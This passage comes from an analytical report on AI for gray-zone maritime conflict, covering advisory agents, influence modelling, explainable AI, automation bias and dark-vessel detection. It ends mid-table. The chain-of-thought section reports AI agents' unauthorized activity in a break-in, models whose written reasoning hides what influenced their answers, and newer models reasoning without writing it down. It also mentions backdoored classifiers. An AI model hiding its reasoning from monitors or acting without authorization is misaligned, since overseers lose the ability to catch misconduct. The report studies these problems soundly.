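In ASIST's third study, the agents advised the players. The University of Southern California's agent used a Bayesian theory of mind and planned recursively, much like an interactive POMDP. *Effectiveness of Teamwork-Level Interventions* (Pynadath, Gurney and colleagues, 2023) reports that the teams it advised had the lowest mission scores of all, but the highest scores for collective effort. The agent gave the least advice and had no model of the rescue task itself, and its builders chose the strengths of the links in its model with "significant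 guesswork". A human adviser didn't significantly improve the mission scores either, so the result is not good evidence that machines in particular are bad at advising.

The teams may also have differed from the start. Pynadath and colleagues' teams had generally scored lower on tests of game skill beforehand. *TRIBE* (Jalal-Kamali, Gurney and colleagues, 2026) later grouped the missions by how the players talked. Of the 28 missions with the California agent, 13 fell into the groups with the lowest scores and 9 into those with the highest. Without an adviser, the numbers were 5 and 16. *TRIBE* concludes that the experiment assigned weaker teams to the agent. But the players were talking while the advisers were at work, so the advice could have caused some of the difference. The earlier skill tests are better evidence that the teams were unequal.

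The content of the advice may have mattered more than the AI adviser's model of the players. *Artificial Social Intelligence in Action* (Williams, Bendell and colleagues, 2023) found that teams scored higher when a larger share of the messages gave information, such as where a victim was. Teams scored lower when a larger share offered encouragement, which made up 30 percent of all advice. In one 15-minute mission, an adviser sent "Keep going! Do your best teamwork" 38 times. These are correlations, and advisers may have sent more encouragement to teams that were struggling.

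Gurney, who worked on the California agent, argues that the rescue tasks were a weak test of theory of mind because teams could succeed without much social reasoning. The criticism is fair, though it comes from someone whose agent did badly in the test. Zhang and Wang (2024) found similar results in another setting. Giving a language-model teammate a theory-of-mind module had no significant effect on team performance, although people understood the agent better and felt that it understood them. That feeling could be a problem in a military team if it leads people to trust an agent that isn't helping them.

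### Modeling a population's response to influence

Another DARPA program, Influence Campaign Awareness and Sensemaking (INCAS), dealt with the beliefs of whole populations. DARPA chose five organizations to lead research teams that would help American analysts detect and understand foreign influence campaigns online (DARPA, 2021). In slides for prospective bidders, DARPA (2020) described existing methods as "ad hoc, manual, slow". Analysts wrote complicated keyword searches and read hundreds or thousands of documents to find a campaign's themes. They used marketing tools to see how people responded. DARPA's *Influence Campaign Awareness and Sensemaking* criticizes these tools for relying on fixed demographic groups and explaining little about geopolitical influence.

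Keller reports in *USC intelligence experts join Protagonist in DARPA INCAS project* that INCAS's software was supposed to find groups by their worldviews, morals and sacred values. Sacred values are those that people refuse to trade for money or convenience. If a rumor claims that a foreign navy will close a reef, one fisherman might share it because he fears losing his income, and another because he considers the reef part of the nation. They may be the same age and come from the same town, but an offer of compensation might calm the first and insult the second.

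The software would work mainly from public sources such as social media and online news, which show what people post and not necessarily what they believe. If 10 percent of a town believes a rumor, and believers are ten times as likely as others to post about it, about 53 percent of the posts about it will come from believers. People may also repeat a claim out of loyalty or fear, or keep quiet about one they accept. DARPA wanted INCAS, which it now lists as complete, to attach a measured level of confidence to its findings. Checking that confidence would require a separate measure of what the population believed, such as a survey.

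### Language models as survey respondents

Surveys are slow and can be dangerous in a conflict zone, so some researchers ask language models to answer the questions in people's place. They describe a person to the model, such as a 45-year-old fisherman with four children, and ask it to answer as that person would. They repeat this with many descriptions and add up the answers. In 2023 Lisa Argyle and colleagues did this with GPT-3, using the backgrounds of real participants in American surveys. The model's answers reproduced many of the differences between groups, such as how they voted.

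The method is less reliable for people who appear less often in the training data. Also in 2023, Esin Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic compared a language model's answers with international surveys. By default, its answers were closest to opinions in the United States and some European and South American countries. Asking it to answer as someone from another country moved its answers closer to that country's, but they sometimes reflected stereotypes. Translating the questions into another language didn't reliably bring the answers closer to those of its speakers. Newer models may do better, but they too have little local text to learn from in languages such as Hausa and Tigrinya.

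Researchers can easily test the method on people unlike those it is meant to model. *Simulating Teams with LLM Agents* (2025) describes Virt-Lab, a system that simulates an ASIST rescue mission and then gives its agents a survey like the one the human players answered, so the two sets of answers can be compared directly. But the 192 players in the earlier ASIST study all lived in the United States, spoke English and played Minecraft. Their average age was 22, and 73 percent were men. Even if the agents' answers matched theirs perfectly, that would reveal little about how people in a Philippine fishing village see a foreign patrol.

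Simulating more people doesn't correct a model's bias. Suppose 40 percent of a village supports the militia, but 60 percent of a model's simulated villagers do. With 10,000 simulated answers, the usual margin of error would be about 1 point, but the estimate would be off by 20. A random sample of 100 real villagers would have a margin of about 10 points and would probably expose the mistake, if people felt safe enough to answer honestly. Simulated respondents are therefore more useful for finding confusing questions before a survey than for replacing it. Analysts have the most reason to use them where nobody can conduct a survey, but errors are also hardest to notice there because there are no real answers to check against.

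### Kallisti and the adversary's view of risk

In February 2025 DARPA asked for proposals for a program to model how adversaries think. DARPA's *Kallisti* (2025) calls for an "algorithmic theory of mind" that represents what an adversary believes about its surroundings, how it weighs risks and rewards, and which strategies it uses to get what it wants. Human experts and algorithms would then explore possible courses of action in simulation. Keller's *Wanted* (2025) reports that the program is meant to help officials deter adversaries or give them incentives to act differently.

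Proposals were due in April 2025. The work is planned to take 30 months in three stages, and teams have to meet DARPA's targets in each stage to continue. A project that started that autumn would run into 2028. DARPA put further details in a restricted addendum, so outsiders may find it hard to judge the results.

COMPASS focused on an adversary's goals and strategy. Kallisti adds beliefs and risks, which makes sense because a threat works only if the other side believes it. Suppose the captain gains 10 points by staying and loses 100 if the ship fires. He should leave if he thinks the chance of fire is above 10 percent. If the real chance is 30 percent but he thinks it is 5 percent, he will stay. A clear warning might change his mind, but a bigger gun won't unless he learns about it.

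Behavior alone often can't show which of these quantities explains a decision. A captain who gains 40 points by staying and correctly puts the chance of fire at 30 percent will stay too. Information could persuade the first captain to leave, but the second would need a stronger threat or a better alternative. To tell them apart, analysts need evidence about what each captain has seen and heard, such as whether he received a radio warning. The same problem arises with governments, whose beliefs are harder to identify because a president, a navy and a local commander may each believe something different.

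### Manipulation and misperception

A model of what people believe can also help someone exploit those beliefs. The Sociable's *An algorithmic Apple of Discord* describes Kallisti, a DARPA program first called Theory of Mind, as an effort to "predict and manipulate" adversaries' behavior. MRC Free Speech America (2025), a conservative advocacy group, alleges that the Pentagon used INCAS to develop ways of covertly changing what people say online. The allegation is unproven, and DARPA's description of INCAS covers only detecting and tracking influence campaigns. But a tool that identifies which values make a group receptive to a rumor would also help someone write a more persuasive one. Gurney lists the possible misuse of such models in conflicts as a priority for ethical research.

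*Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026) examines whether language models can produce beliefs in others by planning and acting as well as by talking. For example, someone who wants a captain to think a ship is unarmed could cover its guns instead of telling him so.

Supporters reply that understanding an adversary's beliefs can prevent a war that neither side wants. *How AI with 'nurtured consciousness' could transform warfare* (James and Brahimi, 2025) calls for simulations of adversaries that promote "strategic empathy", a disciplined effort to understand how others see their interests and the dangers they face. James and Brahimi suggest, for example, that a Chinese commander influenced by the 1979 war with Vietnam might be cautious in mountains, and that a model trained on Chinese military memoirs could pick this up. James, who invests in military AI companies, and Brahimi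 also want regional experts and ethicists to oversee such systems.

The captain's case supports James and Brahimi's main point, since accounting for his possible ignorance halved the estimated chance that he wanted a clash. Their evidence about machines is weaker. They cite language models' success on false-belief tasks, but models that pass those tasks may still mispredict what people will do. Published memoirs also lack whatever their writers or censors preferred to omit. James and Brahimi also want the same systems to help the United States "outpace adversary decision cycles", which could leave an adversary less time to correct its mistakes.

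Manipulation may also be the easier use of these models. A propagandist can send out a thousand versions of a message and see which one spreads without learning why. An officer trying to avoid a clash may have only one chance to judge correctly what a captain believes. If the captain probably doesn't know about the guns, the officer can warn him, but an officer who wanted an excuse to fire could use the same knowledge and keep quiet.

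## Transparency and the user's trust

When an AI system's output indicates that a captain probably doesn't know about a warship's guns, an officer still has to decide whether to believe it. Transparency is the extent to which people can see what a system relied on, its level of confidence and why it gave its output. Its purpose is to help them rely on the system when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. Raising trust in general is a poor goal, because an officer who trusts a faulty system completely may do worse than one who ignores it.

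### Four meanings of transparency

Transparency can mean that users know what data a system was trained on and where it tends to fail. If they know that all its training pictures were taken on calm days, they have reason to doubt its output in a storm. This information describes the system as a whole, so users can't tell from it whether the system is right when it flags a particular fishing boat near a reef as militia.

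A system can also be transparent by showing users its confidence. But even when a rating of "80 percent militia" is well calibrated, about 20 percent of the boats that receive it aren't militia, and the rating doesn't show which ones. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which confidence scores brought people's trust closer to a system's accuracy but, for this reason, didn't make their decisions more accurate.

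A user may instead want a reason for one output, for example that the boat spent nine days tied to six others with its nets stowed. COMPASS's graph served this purpose by connecting hypotheses to the signs supporting them. An analyst can check such a reason against other records, but even a true and relevant reason may not be what led the system to flag the boat.

Finally, transparency can mean understanding a system's internal workings. Engineers can read every parameter of their neural network, but they learn very little from billions of numbers. Researchers therefore look for components that carry particular information, alter them, and see whether the output changes. This helps developers find faults, but few analysts could use it while on duty.

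### What an analyst, a commander and an ally need

*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2017) lists questions that users have for a machine, such as "Why not something else?", "When do you fail?" and "How do I correct an error?" An analyst who works on one boat at a time could use answers to all of them. She needs the records that led the system to flag a boat, the best alternative explanation, and a way to correct the system if it has mistaken boats sheltering from a storm for a militia raft.

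A commander who has an hour to decide whether to send a ship can't recheck the records. He needs to know how often flags like this one have been right in similar conditions, and what new information would change the assessment. He may also have to defend his decision later. In *Explainable AI (XAI)*, a DARPA briefing from July 2021, Turek notes that explanations can help people decide and can also justify actions they have already taken. These uses sometimes conflict, because an explanation written to justify a decision may leave out doubts that would have helped the commander make it.

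An ally has to judge whether the accusing government is both honest and competent. A confidence score from another country's secret system gives the ally almost nothing to check. The ally needs evidence its own experts can examine, such as original photographs and a ship's track, and a record of who has handled that evidence.

### How explanations can mislead

Some explanations highlight the parts of an input that affected the output most. Software might cover each part of a photograph in turn and measure how far the militia score falls. The resulting map shows which areas affected the score but not why. If the area between two hulls is highlighted, the model may have detected ropes or reacted to glare. The map can also miss important cues. If the ropes or the hull color would each be enough to trigger the flag, covering only one changes nothing, so neither appears to matter.

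An explanation by example shows past cases that the system rates as similar, such as four known militia boats. An analyst may notice that the boats have only the evening light in common. But she may also accept the comparison because the examples look convincing, and mislabeled examples will support the same mistake.

A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have produced a different output, such as "the system would not have flagged this boat if it had left after two days". This is easy to understand, but usually many changes would have altered the output, and the software picks one. The statement also describes the model, not the crew, whose orders would be the same whether they stayed for two days or nine.

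Cited evidence lets a reader check a claim against a document or sensor record. Language models sometimes cite articles that don't exist, and a real document may not support the claim attached to it. Checking the citations can catch both errors, but it won't reveal contrary evidence that the model left out. Even when five news reports support a claim, they may all be repeating one rumor.

A language model can also write out its reasoning before it answers, a practice called chain of thought. The text reads like an account of how the model reached its answer, so it is persuasive even when it omits the real cause.

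### DARPA's Explainable AI program

DARPA planned its Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) program in 2015 and ran it from 2017 to 2021, according to Gunning, Vorm and colleagues (2021). Gunning and Aha write in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* that the goal was systems that users could understand and "appropriately trust". Some teams developed explainable models and ways of presenting the explanations, while others studied the psychology of explanation. The program covered data analysis, where a system explains a recommendation to an analyst, and autonomy, where it explains its actions to an operator.

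DARPA began with the view that the most accurate methods were usually the hardest to explain, and the teams tried three ways to address this. Some changed neural networks to learn features a person could recognize. Others used methods that were more structured or causal from the start. Still others treated the model as a black box, experimented with its inputs, and built a simpler model that approximated its behavior. The simpler model can be wrong in the unusual cases where a user most needs an explanation.

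Turek's briefing describes a method called Guided Zoom, which compared the evidence behind a classification with the evidence the network had relied on in training, and corrected some of the mistakes. It raised accuracy at telling similar aircraft apart from 87.5 to 88.9 percent, which removed about one error in nine. The briefing also describes a tool that helped people find classifiers that an attacker had poisoned with a hidden trigger. A person using it did better than the automated detectors of 2020. The same work showed that an attacker didn't need the exact trigger to exploit a poisoned model, so parties other than the one that poisoned it could exploit it too.

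In another project, radiologists saw examples chosen to explain why an algorithm had or hadn't diagnosed a collapsed lung. They became better at predicting the algorithm's answer than at predicting whether the patient had the condition. Such explanations can help a developer test the algorithm, but a doctor needs to know when the algorithm is wrong about the patient.

About 12,700 people took part in the program's user studies, 10,800 of them without supervision, for example through online job sites. Users preferred systems that explained their decisions. Explanations improved performance only when the task was hard enough for help to matter, and the effort of interpreting them could make performance worse. Explanations helped more when the AI was wrong. Letting users give a system advice, such as a rule for a self-driving car, raised their trust more than explanations alone did.

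The briefing gives no figures for how much explanations improved decisions, and a preference for explanations is weak evidence that they help. The wider field has done even less testing. MIT Lincoln Laboratory reviewed 18,254 papers on explainable AI and found that only 126, or 0.7 percent, had tested their methods on people. Many of the reviewed papers never claimed to make anything clearer to people, but about half of those that did hadn't tested the claim.

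### Whether written reasoning shows the real cause

Researchers can test written reasoning by planting a hint. They ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with an added remark such as "an expert thinks the answer is C". If the model switches to C, the remark probably caused the change, and honest reasoning should mention it. The usual score is

faithfulness = switched answers whose reasoning admits the hint's influence / all answers switched by the hint.

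*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) ran this test on 12 openly available models with 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The models disclosed the hint's influence in 39.7 to 89.9 percent of cases, and a model's family and training predicted its rate better than its size did. Earlier tests had found rates of 25 percent for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 percent for the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. When the hint was the user's own opinion, the rate was only 53.9 percent. If an analyst mentions that her commander suspects the militia, a model may therefore repeat the commander's opinion and give other reasons for it, without disclosing that the opinion influenced its answer.

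Using a keyword search, Young found that models acknowledged the hint in about 87.5 percent of their private reasoning but only 28.6 percent of their final answers. The exact percentages are uncertain, since three ways of classifying the same responses produced overall rates up to 12.9 points apart. Users often see only the answer and perhaps a summary of the reasoning. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), OpenAI shows outsiders only summaries of its models' reasoning, while Anthropic's software has settings for showing the full text, a summary or neither.

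Even reasoning that hides nothing may not show which steps mattered. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured this by stopping small models after each step and letting them finish the problem 50 times. The importance of a step is

chance of reaching the final answer after the step − chance before it.

In one geometry problem, a model twice wrote that it might have made an error. The first remark changed nothing, but the second led it to a misplaced point and raised the chance from about 52 to 94 percent. Other language models that read the text could identify important steps better than a simple baseline, but far less well than was possible with the measurements.

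An AI's answer can be correct even when its reasoning is flawed. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) reports that correct answers to arithmetic problems often came with invalid reasoning, especially on harder problems. An analyst who rejected every answer with a faulty step would discard many correct ones.

Written reasoning is probably more useful for catching misconduct than for explaining a judgment. A model that needs to write down its steps to finish a task has trouble hiding a forbidden plan. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reports that OpenAI believes monitoring its agents' reasoning would probably have caught their unauthorized activity in the 2026 Hugging Face break-in if the monitor had been running. But OpenAI also reported "a substantial decrease" in how well people can monitor the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, which can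 do far more without writing anything down. Google reported a similar but milder problem with Gemini 4 Argon.

Looking inside a model doesn't necessarily solve this. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that found internal signals that influenced how models reasoned about software flaws. Yet a monitor that had the correct answers did no better than always choosing the most common result. In another experiment, a monitor could tell when a hint had changed an answer, but seven kinds of internal analysis failed to isolate a compact mechanism behind the change. An agency can therefore understand part of a model without being able to monitor it, and vice versa.

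### Explanations and over-reliance

Over-reliance means accepting a system's output when it is wrong. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) had people judge the fat content of meals with help from a simulated AI. Its answers were explained with either pictures of similar meals or a list of the ingredients it had recognized. People caught more of the AI's errors with the pictures but trusted and preferred the lists. A separate group, who only had to predict what the AI would decide, preferred the pictures. A developer who asked users which explanation they liked could therefore have chosen the one that led to more over-reliance.

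A second experiment, *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), tested ways to make people think before they agreed with an AI. The 199 participants had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrates in a meal and replace it. The simulated AI was right 75 percent of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to ask for them, wait 30 seconds, or make their own choice first.

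When the AI was wrong, people working without it found the right ingredient 49 percent of the time, compared with 8 percent for those who saw its suggestion and explanation immediately and 27 percent for those who had to stop and think. Across all questions, whether the AI was right or wrong, the two groups with AI help scored 56 and 57 percent, and people without it scored 42 percent. The explanations failed to prevent the harm from wrong suggestions, but the experiment can't show how much of that harm they caused, because no group saw suggestions without explanations. Participants also tended to like and trust the system less when it did more to prevent over-reliance.

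Palod and colleagues ran a similar test with a language model. They gave difficult science and mathematics problems to 125 people with a high school education, most of whom couldn't solve them on their own. Each person judged eight of the model's answers, four of which were wrong.

| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 60% | 54% |
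| The model's full reasoning | 75% | 54% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 66% | 51% |
| An argument for the answer | 74% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against it | 68% | 47% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning persuades people whether or not the answer is right. Their figures support this for the one-sided argument, but people who read the full reasoning accepted no more wrong answers than people who saw only the answer. People who read arguments for and against the answer did best, but each group made only about 100 judgments of wrong answers, so a 7-point difference could easily be chance. People also rated the one-sided argument most helpful for understanding how the AI reached its answer, although a different model wrote it afterward.

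Other work gives some support for citing evidence. Palod and colleagues mention an experiment in which explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while sources and visible inconsistencies made them rely less on wrong ones. For the reef, it would make sense for an analyst to record her own judgment before seeing the evidence for and against the militia explanation. This takes time, so a busy watch officer would need to save it for cases where a mistake would be serious.

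### Automation bias and its opposite

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. In 2003, failures in the tracking and identification systems of Patriot missile batteries contributed to two accidents that killed three people, in part because established practice favored the automated settings. The opposite error, algorithm aversion, is rejecting good advice because it comes from a machine. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites the USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after its crew rejected the Aegis system's correct identification of the aircraft as civilian.

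In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) studied both errors in 9,000 adults from nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the shape of their wings and tails. After five practice rounds, they had 7 or 10 seconds to identify each of ten partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. They were told that the adviser had either "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still being tested.

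People who knew least about AI had a 20 percent chance of changing their answer after AI advice, compared with 25 percent for people with some background and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn explain this with the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding. These figures measure reliance more than bias, because changing an answer is sometimes correct.

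People also changed their answers slightly more often when the adviser was described as extensively tested. The experimenters had assigned right and wrong advice at random, so the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right. Outside an experiment, a well-tested system deserves more trust, but the result suggests that a claim of testing can persuade people who never see the test results.

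Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Cadets changed their answers to match wrong AI advice in 3.9 percent of the easier rounds with AI advice, and the public did so in 9 percent. In the easier rounds where the advice was wrong, the estimated rates were about 8 and 18 percent. The cadets' training may explain the difference, but they also did much better in the practice rounds, and the public had answered in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot.

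Both groups appeared to reject correct advice in about 45 percent of rounds, but this figure is probably misleading because it seems to include rounds where the advice agreed with a cadet's first answer and there was nothing to change. The 236 cadets each played five easier rounds with a four-in-nine chance of AI advice, which would produce about 524 easier rounds with advice, and the comparison covers 516. The finding about wrong advice is more secure, but it concerns aircraft that a person could identify by sight, and a person cannot check a militia captain's intent that way.

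### Influence Benchmarks

An AI system can also change its user's judgment gradually over many conversations. DARPA's Influence Benchmarks effort aims to measure such shifts. In a call for proposals that closed in October 2026, DARPA worried that AI agents could pass hidden biases on to military users, talk them out of correct decisions, encourage delusions or erode discipline.

The agency wants a simulated market in which AI agents bid against each other while a stream of invented news changes what the goods seem to be worth. The first version must include agents built on at least ten different language models. Testers would see only what each agent receives and produces, so they could compare systems whose developers keep the internal workings secret. Decades of economic research on human bidding give testers a standard for comparison. Testers would see from the bids whether an agent kept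 overpaying after alarming news or misled its partners.

In the second phase, at least one AI agent would play the human user. The tested system would advise this agent, and researchers would look for changes in its behavior. This is inexpensive and harms nobody, but the agent may resist advice that would sway a tired lieutenant, or accept advice the lieutenant would dismiss. The market also has a measurable best outcome, in which the goods go to the bidders who value them most, while a dispute over a reef may have none. The first phase would take one year and the second two, and no results exist yet.

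A test with real users could use the before-and-after design of the aircraft experiment. Suppose 100 analysts judge a case, and 60 are right before they consult an AI adviser. The adviser corrects 20 of the other 40 but misleads 10 of the 60, so 70 end up right. Overall accuracy improves, but one in six of the analysts who had been right is now wrong. If those 10 errors all favor the same suspect, the adviser has a bias that overall accuracy does not show.

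### Showing evidence without giving it away

Attribution adds a problem that most research on explanation ignores. A government that accuses another of sending militia boats has to persuade people who can't see its secret evidence. Showing that evidence may expose an informant or reveal how the government intercepted a radio message, and the adversary learns what to hide next time.

Suppose a government starts with a 20 percent probability that a neighbor ordered the boats to a reef, or odds of 1 to 4. It has a photograph that makes the accusation 3 times as likely, a ship's track that makes it twice as likely, and an intercepted order that makes it 10 times as likely, where each figure multiplies the odds. If the three are independent, the odds become

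1/4 × 3 × 2 × 10 = 15, or about 94 percent.

An ally that sees only the photograph and the track gets odds of 1.5 to 1, or a probability of 60 percent, which is the right conclusion from that evidence.

The ally can also treat the accusation as evidence. Suppose the government would claim to have secret proof 90 percent of the time when the neighbor was guilty and 30 percent of the time when it was not. The claim triples the odds of guilt from 1.5 to 4.5, which raises the ally's estimate to 82 percent. If an earlier accusation turned out to be false, the ally might raise the 30 percent figure to 60 percent, and its estimate would reach only 69 percent. A false accusation therefore makes later true ones harder to prove without revealing sources.

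AI explanations can make disclosure more dangerous. A counterfactual such as "the system would not have flagged these boats if they had anchored 50 meters apart" is almost an instruction for avoiding detection. A highlighted photograph shows which cue to remove, and cited evidence may identify a source. Written reasoning can reveal all of this at once. A system's overall error rate reveals much less, but it is little help in judging a particular accusation.

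A government can partly solve this problem by using the secret source to decide where to look and then collecting evidence that anyone can check. After intercepting the order, it could buy commercial satellite images of the harbor where the boats loaded fuel. The adversary may still wonder why the images cover that harbor on that day. Sharing the intercept privately with a few allies protects the source better but won't persuade neutral governments or the public. Waiting until the source no longer matters protects it completely, but by then the boats may have become a permanent presence at the reef.

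### When testing can replace explanation

People rely on many instruments they can't explain. A ship's captain may not know how radar separates a hull from the waves, but knows from long use when to trust it. Tested reliability can replace explanation for AI too, if the correct answers become known, the test cases resemble future ones, and there are enough of them. Detecting ships in satellite images meets these conditions fairly well. Analysts can check thousands of images, and a commander gains more from knowing the error rate in hazy weather than from seeing a map of the pixels that influenced the result.

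Attribution provides too few cases with known answers for users to learn from experience how far to trust the software. Even with a perfect score on 60 random cases, the software could still have an error rate as high as about 5 percent. A government that makes five serious attributions a year would need 12 years to collect 60 cases, and by then both the software and the adversary's methods would have changed. In many cases, nobody would ever learn the right answer.

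An ally could test part of such a system without learning how it works, by supplying past cases whose answers only the ally knows and checking how often the system gets them right. This would suit narrow tasks such as matching a photograph to a known vessel, but it wouldn't reveal who gave the crew its orders. The accusing government might also refuse the test, because its choice of which cases to attempt could show what it can see.

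Explanation is also necessary when the user has information the system lacks. An analyst who sees that the flag depends on nine days at anchor can point out that a storm closed the harbor for eight of them. A good test record alone would not have given her a reason to check. And a fisherman whose boat a navy has seized is entitled to hear the evidence against him, even if the system is right about 95 boats in 100.

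## Detecting ships, sabotage and influence campaigns in practice

In gray-zone conflict, an AI system is useful if it helps people make better or faster decisions than they would without it. A system can be accurate and well explained without doing this. For example, if a cable company phones the coast guard at noon to report a ship dragging its anchor across a cable, a correct AI warning at 11:00 would have gained an hour. The same warning at 12:10 would not have helped, because the coast guard already knew about the ship.

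Officials must work through four steps after such an event. They first detect that something has happened, such as a ship going silent near a cable. They then identify the actor by finding out which ship it was and who was in charge of it. Next, they judge intent, including whether the crew made a mistake, was careless or meant to do harm, and whether anyone gave them orders. Finally, they publicly attribute the act. A system can help a great deal with one step and not at all with the next, so a single accuracy figure is a poor measure of its usefulness.

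### Ships that hide their positions

Most large ships must by law broadcast their identity, position, course and speed by radio, using the Automatic Identification System (AIS). A crew can switch the transmitter off or make it send a false position. Specialists call ships that do not broadcast "dark vessels".

To find them, analysts compare the broadcasts with satellite images. The most useful images come from synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which sends microwave pulses toward the sea and builds a picture from the echoes. It works at night and through clouds, and a steel ship usually appears as a bright spot on darker water. A trained model distinguishes ships from other bright objects, such as oil platforms and wind turbines. Software then uses each ship's broadcasts to estimate its position when the satellite passed, and pairs each radar detection with the closest plausible ship. A detection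 with no match may be a dark vessel, while an unmatched broadcast may give a false position or come from a boat too small for the radar to detect.

Matching radar detections to ships' broadcasts becomes unreliable when the broadcasts are far apart in time. At 12 knots a ship covers about 370 meters a minute, so half an hour after its last broadcast it could be anywhere within 11 kilometers of its last known position. On the open ocean there may be only one radar detection in that area, but in a busy strait there may be a dozen.

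*Satellite mapping reveals extensive industrial activity at sea* applied deep learning to satellite images and tracking data from coastal waters around the world between 2017 and 2021. It found that 72 to 76 percent of industrial fishing vessels were missing from public tracking, as was 21 to 30 percent of transport and energy vessel activity. Much of the untracked fishing took place around South Asia, Southeast Asia and Africa. Global Fishing Watch's *Study reveals 75 percent of the world's industrial fishing vessels are hidden* reports that seven of every ten fishing vessels detected were in Asia, although public data had suggested that Asia and Europe had similar amounts of fishing. At the first step, then, AI has produced knowledge that people could hardly have collected by hand.

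Estimates like these depend on the detection rate, the share of ships present that the radar picks up. It is easiest to measure on ships that broadcast their positions. But this rate can be too high for dark vessels, which don't broadcast and may be smaller or made of wood, which reflects less radar. Suppose a region has 100 broadcasting vessels and 300 dark ones, and the radar detects 90 percent of the first group and 60 percent of the second. It detects 180 dark vessels. Researchers who correct for misses with the 90 percent rate will estimate that there are 200, and will put the untracked share at 67 percent when it is really 75 percent.

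Most dark vessels are also not suspicious. Global Fishing Watch notes that the law doesn't require every boat to broadcast, so raising an alarm for each unmatched detection would flag many lawful fishing boats. Paltrinieri, Diecidue and colleagues (2026) try to filter out these boats in *SAR Vessel Detection and Gross Tonnage Estimation from Heterogeneous Datasets*. Whether a ship must carry a transmitter depends on its gross tonnage, a measure of internal volume. No public set of radar images was suitable for training one model to both find ships and estimate their tonnage, so they trained a model to estimate each ship's position, type and dimensions, and used a second model to derive the tonnage from the type and size. This should cut false alarms, although a small error in length could still put a ship on the wrong side of the legal limit.

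*DarkVesselNet* (Sharma, 2026) combines more kinds of evidence: radar, ordinary satellite photographs, gaps in a ship's broadcasts, and background information such as coastlines and port activity. It outputs the probability that a ship is a dark vessel and a record of the reasoning. Sharma calls it a "reference architecture", and it is better read as a design for such systems than as proof of how well they work at sea.

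These methods let AI do part of the second step, since they can show what kind of ship is present. Identifying the specific ship takes a sharper image or a track that leads back to a port. Intent is harder still to determine, because a ship with its transmitter off appears as the same unmatched bright spot whatever the reason. Captains switch off their transmitters to evade sanctions, to hide a good fishing ground from competitors, or to hide their position from pirates, and sometimes the equipment fails.

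Crews can also adapt to the matching. Imaging satellites follow predictable orbits, and many pass over a given place only every few days, so a captain can look up when it is safe to stop broadcasting the ship's position. A ship can also broadcast its true position under another ship's name. The software will then match the radar detection to that broadcast and raise no alarm.

Evidence that tracking has changed decisions is mixed. Marine Industry News' *'Dark fleet' of industrial fishing undetectable by authorities* reports that in late 2023 Spain sanctioned 25 of its own fishing vessels for repeatedly switching off their tracking devices without cause, with fines of up to €60,000. Spanish law forbids this, so the government did not have to prove what the crews were hiding. Similar laws would let other governments largely avoid the question of intent. But gaps in a ship's broadcasts show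 up in ordinary tracking records, so the Spanish decision may not have needed AI.

Britain has had trouble stopping sanctioned ships even when officials know they are passing through its waters. In March 2026 its government announced a program against Russia's "shadow fleet", aging ships with obscure owners that carry goods in breach of sanctions. In the Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy's *Oral evidence* (2026), a member of Parliament told the armed forces minister, Al Carns, that 63 sanctioned ships had passed through British territorial waters by mid-May and that British forces had stopped none of them. Carns confirmed this and explained that each boarding depends on the ship's flag, its location and the precedent it would set. He also said the announcement had made some ships change their routes and tied down a Russian frigate in the Channel. Better detection would not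 have removed the legal obstacles to boarding.

Detection could still be much better elsewhere. HM Government told the same committee in written evidence from March 2025 that coastal radar covers only about 22 percent of the United Kingdom's exclusive economic zone, the waters where it controls fishing and seabed resources. Beyond that range, officials rely heavily on ships' own reports.

### Nordic Warden and the Baltic cables

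On December 25, 2024, the shadow fleet tanker *Eagle S* damaged Estlink 2, a power cable between Finland and Estonia. In response, the Joint Expeditionary Force activated Nordic Warden, a warning system it had tried out the previous summer, in January 2025. The force is a group of ten northern European countries led by the United Kingdom.

The UK Government's *Joint Expeditionary Force activates UK-led reaction system to track threats* describes a system that uses AI to combine AIS broadcasts with other data and calculate the risk from each ship that enters one of 22 areas, including parts of the North Sea and the Baltic. Staff have also registered specific shadow fleet ships in advance to watch them closely. When the system rates a ship as a potential risk, it tracks the ship in real time and sends a warning to NATO and the force's ten member countries.

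The score estimates the danger to a cable, which is the same whether a crew is hostile or incompetent. John Healey, then defense secretary, said the system would help against both sabotage and "extreme negligence". This design is sensible for a warning, but it means the system covers only the first two steps. A watch list also has limits. A list of Russian oil tankers would not have included the Chinese container ship that broke a gas pipeline in 2023.

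The government's announcement doesn't give the number of alerts, false alarms or incidents prevented. False alarms probably far outnumber real ones because sabotage is rare, as militia boats are in the search for them. HM Government counts 150 to 200 cable faults a year worldwide and attributes most to fishing, merchant ships and movements of the seabed. Telecoms minister Chris Bryant said in the Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy's *Oral evidence* (2025) that British waters have about one break a month, all apparently accidental.

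Courts and prosecutors have since dealt with four Baltic cases, with very different results.

| Ship and date | What it damaged | Evidence of the cause | Legal outcome by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
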